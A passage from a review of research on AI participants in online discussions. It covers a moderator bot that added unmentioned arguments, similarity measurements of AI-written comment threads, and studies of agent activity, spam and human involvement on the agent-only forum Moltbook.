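Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a bot with a narrower task. Sixty-six experts supplied arguments for and against using AI in healthcare. Groups of four or five people in Britain then discussed the question for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the conversation with the experts' arguments, picked one that nobody had mentioned and introduced it with "Have you considered...?" The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, and varied what the bot was called. The table shows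 how many different arguments the people in a group mentioned on average, not counting the bot's messages.

| Name in the chat | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | – | 16.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | – | 16.6 |

The bot worked best as a moderator. In the second experiment, it did not significantly change the number of arguments per person when it appeared as a participant, with or without an AI label. The label made no significant difference in either role. People accepted a disclosed bot about as well as an undisclosed one, at least on a subject where few had fixed opinions.

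The bot introduced three arguments in each discussion, and the groups gained one or two. A person who answered the bot's point about rare symptoms would count as having mentioned it, so replies to the bot could account for the whole gain. Such replies would still be useful, but they would not show that the bot helped anyone think of arguments for themselves. The count is also approximate, because GPT-4o identified the arguments and its labels matched those of two researchers in 80 per cent of the comments they checked.

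The participants noticed more new arguments but did not rate the discussion as open to a wider range of viewpoints. In the second experiment, they felt that people had less opportunity to contribute whenever the bot was present. Three of its four versions also made the discussion seem less representative, by 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations. The bot had no effect on how evenly people took part, although Vuk and colleagues write in their closing discussion that it supported more balanced participation. They suggest that the bot's arguments sometimes interrupted the exchange because it chose them at random from those not yet raised.

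### Why the results differ

The studies that found benefits left out some of the text most likely to do harm. The agents and the argument bot added their own comments, but Chakraborty and colleagues measured similarity only among the students' posts, and Vuk and colleagues counted only the arguments that people made. Dull AI comments therefore could not directly lower either score. The writing tools changed what people posted under their own names, and Møller and colleagues' participants rated whatever appeared in the discussion, including text that a tool had helped to write.

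The effect of an AI participant also depends on the pace of the discussion. In a thread that stays open for days, most people leave before anyone answers them, so an agent that replies at once gives them a reply they would otherwise miss. In a ten-minute chat, five people are already waiting to speak. Longer comments take time to read, and a bot's new argument competes with the ones people are trying to finish. Information overload theory would predict that the same extra comment helps in a quiet thread but annoys people in a busy one.

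The topics also differed. Someone who tells a funny story about a dog will probably welcome a question about it, but a friendly question may add little to an argument about basic income. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that results could differ for contentious topics and for communities more varied than a class of students.

The studies disagree less where they measured similar things. The AI tools and bots could change the number of replies or arguments, but participants' opinions of the discussion mostly stayed the same or got worse. The main exception was the students who felt more heard by the generic agents. Separating the effects of pace and type of AI would require an experiment that put the same agent in a live chat and a slow thread on the same subject and used the same ratings in both.

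### How alike AI comments are

Before their experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues simulated threads in which AI wrote all the new comments. They took 120 Reddit posts on four subjects and had GPT-5.2 continue each discussion with 15 comments, one after another. In some runs the model saw only the post, and in others it also saw up to 25 of the original human comments. They then turned each comment into a vector and calculated

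average similarity = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(i, j),

where n is the number of comments, the sum covers every pair, and cos(i, j) is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the comments have little in common. The table also includes real threads from Moltbook.

| Subject | People on Reddit | Generic AI | AI with personas | Moltbook |
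|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0.253 | 0.595 | 0.447 | 0.328 |
| Gaming | 0.220 | 0.548 | 0.458 | 0.272 |
| Relationships | 0.245 | 0.560 | 0.521 | 0.334 |
| Entertainment | 0.180 | 0.463 | 0.406 | 0.312 |
| All | 0.225 | 0.541 | 0.458 | 0.321 |

The generic AI comments were more than twice as similar to one another as the human comments were. Giving the model 68 different personas removed only about a quarter of the gap. The generic AI comments were also longer, averaging 79 words compared with 34 for people, which may have made them more alike. But length does not explain most of the difference, because the persona comments averaged only 36 words and were still about twice as alike as the human ones.

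Making the AI commenters more representative did not make the discussion more varied either. When the researchers had the software pick women's personas more often for threads about technology, the discussion turned more towards caregiving, job loss and everyday usability, but the average similarity stayed the same.

Some of the human variety probably consists of off-topic jokes and misunderstandings. The model also had instructions to prefer answering a specific comment over answering the post, which would make it repeat that comment's subject. For both reasons, the ratio of 0.541 to 0.225 overstates how many useful ideas were missing from the AI threads, though they may still have been less rich than the human ones.

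The AI comments were also much less toxic, with an average score of about 0.03 on the Detoxify classifier, compared with 0.11 for people's comments.

How much more uniform AI makes a mixed thread depends on its share of the comments. Fifteen comments form 105 pairs. If AI wrote three of the comments, only three pairs would consist of two AI comments, but if it wrote ten, 45 would. Suppose those pairs have a similarity of 0.541 and all others have the human average of 0.225. The thread's average would then rise to 0.234 with three AI comments and to 0.360 with ten. Because the number of AI pairs grows roughly with the square of AI's share, a forum could contain a small but growing amount of machine-generated text for a long time before readers noticed that the comments sounded alike.

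### How agents post on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026, and Meta bought it on 10 March. It has votes, threaded comments and topic communities like Reddit's, but only AI agents are supposed to post, and people are "welcome to observe", according to its home page. That page listed over 2.8 million agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), but most never wrote anything. For *Form Without Function* (2026), Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first six weeks and found posts by only 120,811 agents.

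Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model carry out tasks on its owner's computer. Once the owner installs Moltbook as an add-on, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps writing a comment or a post. Because these visits are scheduled, they don't show whether the discussion was worth returning to.

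Usenet's regulars had to correct newcomers one at a time, whereas Moltbook's staff could change the behaviour of thousands of agents by editing the checklist. When they redesigned it in early March, daily posts halved. But agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step on the list.

### Replies, repetition and spam

Holtz (2026) found in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* that 94.6 per cent of posts in Moltbook's first three and a half days received a comment, half of them within 24 seconds, but 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply. Over the longer period that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, only 40.4 per cent of posts received a comment. One reason is that the agents' behaviour changed abruptly. On one day in early February they wrote 2.2 million comments, but about a week later they were publishing up to 149,000 posts a day and fewer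 than 10,000 comments.

In 85.6 per cent of the threads with comments, none of the comments received a reply. The true share may be lower, because Moltbook does not supply all the nested replies in a long thread and the researchers collected only about 7,000 busy threads in full. In 91.4 per cent of threads, the agent that started the discussion never commented. On Reddit, people take part in 30 to 40 per cent of the threads they start, according to research that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite.

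Votes did little to sort the comments, since 97.3 per cent received no upvotes. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 10 per cent of posts received 96.64 per cent of the upvotes on posts. The length of a post had almost no correlation with its upvotes (0.06).

Much of the text was copied. Holtz found that 34.1 per cent of messages were exact duplicates, including advertisements for a Trump-themed cryptocurrency and requests to send money. Holtz states that seven messages made up 16.1 per cent of everything posted, but the copies listed in the paper add up to 9,639 of about 129,000 messages, or 7.5 per cent. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that 51.2 per cent of comments were exact duplicates. One text appeared 10,637 times. More of the posts were original, at 79.4 per cent. Half of the communities with any posts were active for less than two hours.

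Moltbook's spam filter flagged 10 per cent of posts and 1.1 per cent of comments in Zerhoudi and colleagues' collection. If copying was anywhere near as common in that collection, the filter missed most of it.

This copying seems hard to reconcile with Chakraborty and colleagues' table, in which Moltbook's threads are more varied than the simulated ones. They suggest that Moltbook benefits from having agents based on different language models. Another explanation is that their measure only compares comments within a thread. If a bot pastes the same advertisement once into each of 10,000 threads, no thread contains two copies, and an advertisement unrelated to the discussion even lowers the average similarity. A reader would notice the repetition only after opening several threads. The sample of 485 threads may also have contained less spam than the site as a whole.

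De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) give a more favourable description in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, based on over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. They found several patterns familiar from human forums, such as a few very popular posts among many ignored ones and attention that fades with time. Unlike on human forums, upvotes grew more slowly than the number of comments. They conclude that groups of agents and groups of people share structural similarities. But as Holtz points out, networks that are not social can have some of the same large-scale patterns. Whether agents answer replies to their comments is a better test of conversation, and Moltbook did badly on it.

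### Human involvement and readers' interest

People influence Moltbook more than its slogan suggests. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that owners write the files that define an agent's personality, opinions and posting habits, and that some people got past the site's checks to run large spam campaigns. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one person may control several agents and that some posts may come from humans imitating agents. A high volume of posts still indicates automation. *Autoreflection* (2026) counted 310 posts and 6,224 comments by an agent called eudaemon_0 in eleven days, or about one comment every two and a half minutes.

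The posts that made Moltbook famous may have been among the least autonomous. Newspapers and social media spread stories of agents claiming to be conscious, founding a religion and writing manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traced six such phenomena to the agents that started them and found signs of human involvement in four. The study treated irregular timing as suggesting that an agent's owner had stepped in, because an agent that follows the checklist should post at fairly regular intervals. It also checked whether a subject became rarer after the site restarted from a shutdown forced by a security breach.

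Irregular timing by itself is weak evidence that a person prompted an agent's posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents they examined posted irregularly, but in bursts with less than a second between many messages, which is faster than any human could type. A script that sends comments in batches would therefore look irregular too. The two studies examined different agents, and the drop after the restart is separate evidence, so people probably did prompt some of the famous posts, though how many is less certain.

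None of these studies counted Moltbook's human readers. Agents cast the upvotes and write the posts, so neither count measures human readership. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) covers 78 days and shows no sudden change in activity when Meta bought the site, but agents would have kept following their checklists even with no human readers.

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found that the agents' activity surged in the second week and then declined. Only hundreds of agents remained active for three months or more, compared with tens of thousands that lasted less than two weeks. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7 per cent of agents with at least five posts or comments had stopped by early March. They counted an agent as stopped after two days of silence, a rule that would also count many people who visit a forum once a week as having stopped. Still, agents stop when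 their owners switch them off or remove the add-on, so the decline suggests that many owners lost interest.

Some posts probably interested people. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces one from 6 February in which an agent mocks the others for writing about freedom while their owners are asleep. "You're not exercising agency," it writes. "You're filling the gap." The post has a clear target and a point of view, unlike the thousands of copied advertisements around it. But readers may have enjoyed it because an AI had apparently written it, and that novelty would not make an AI's comments more interesting on an ordinary bicycle forum.
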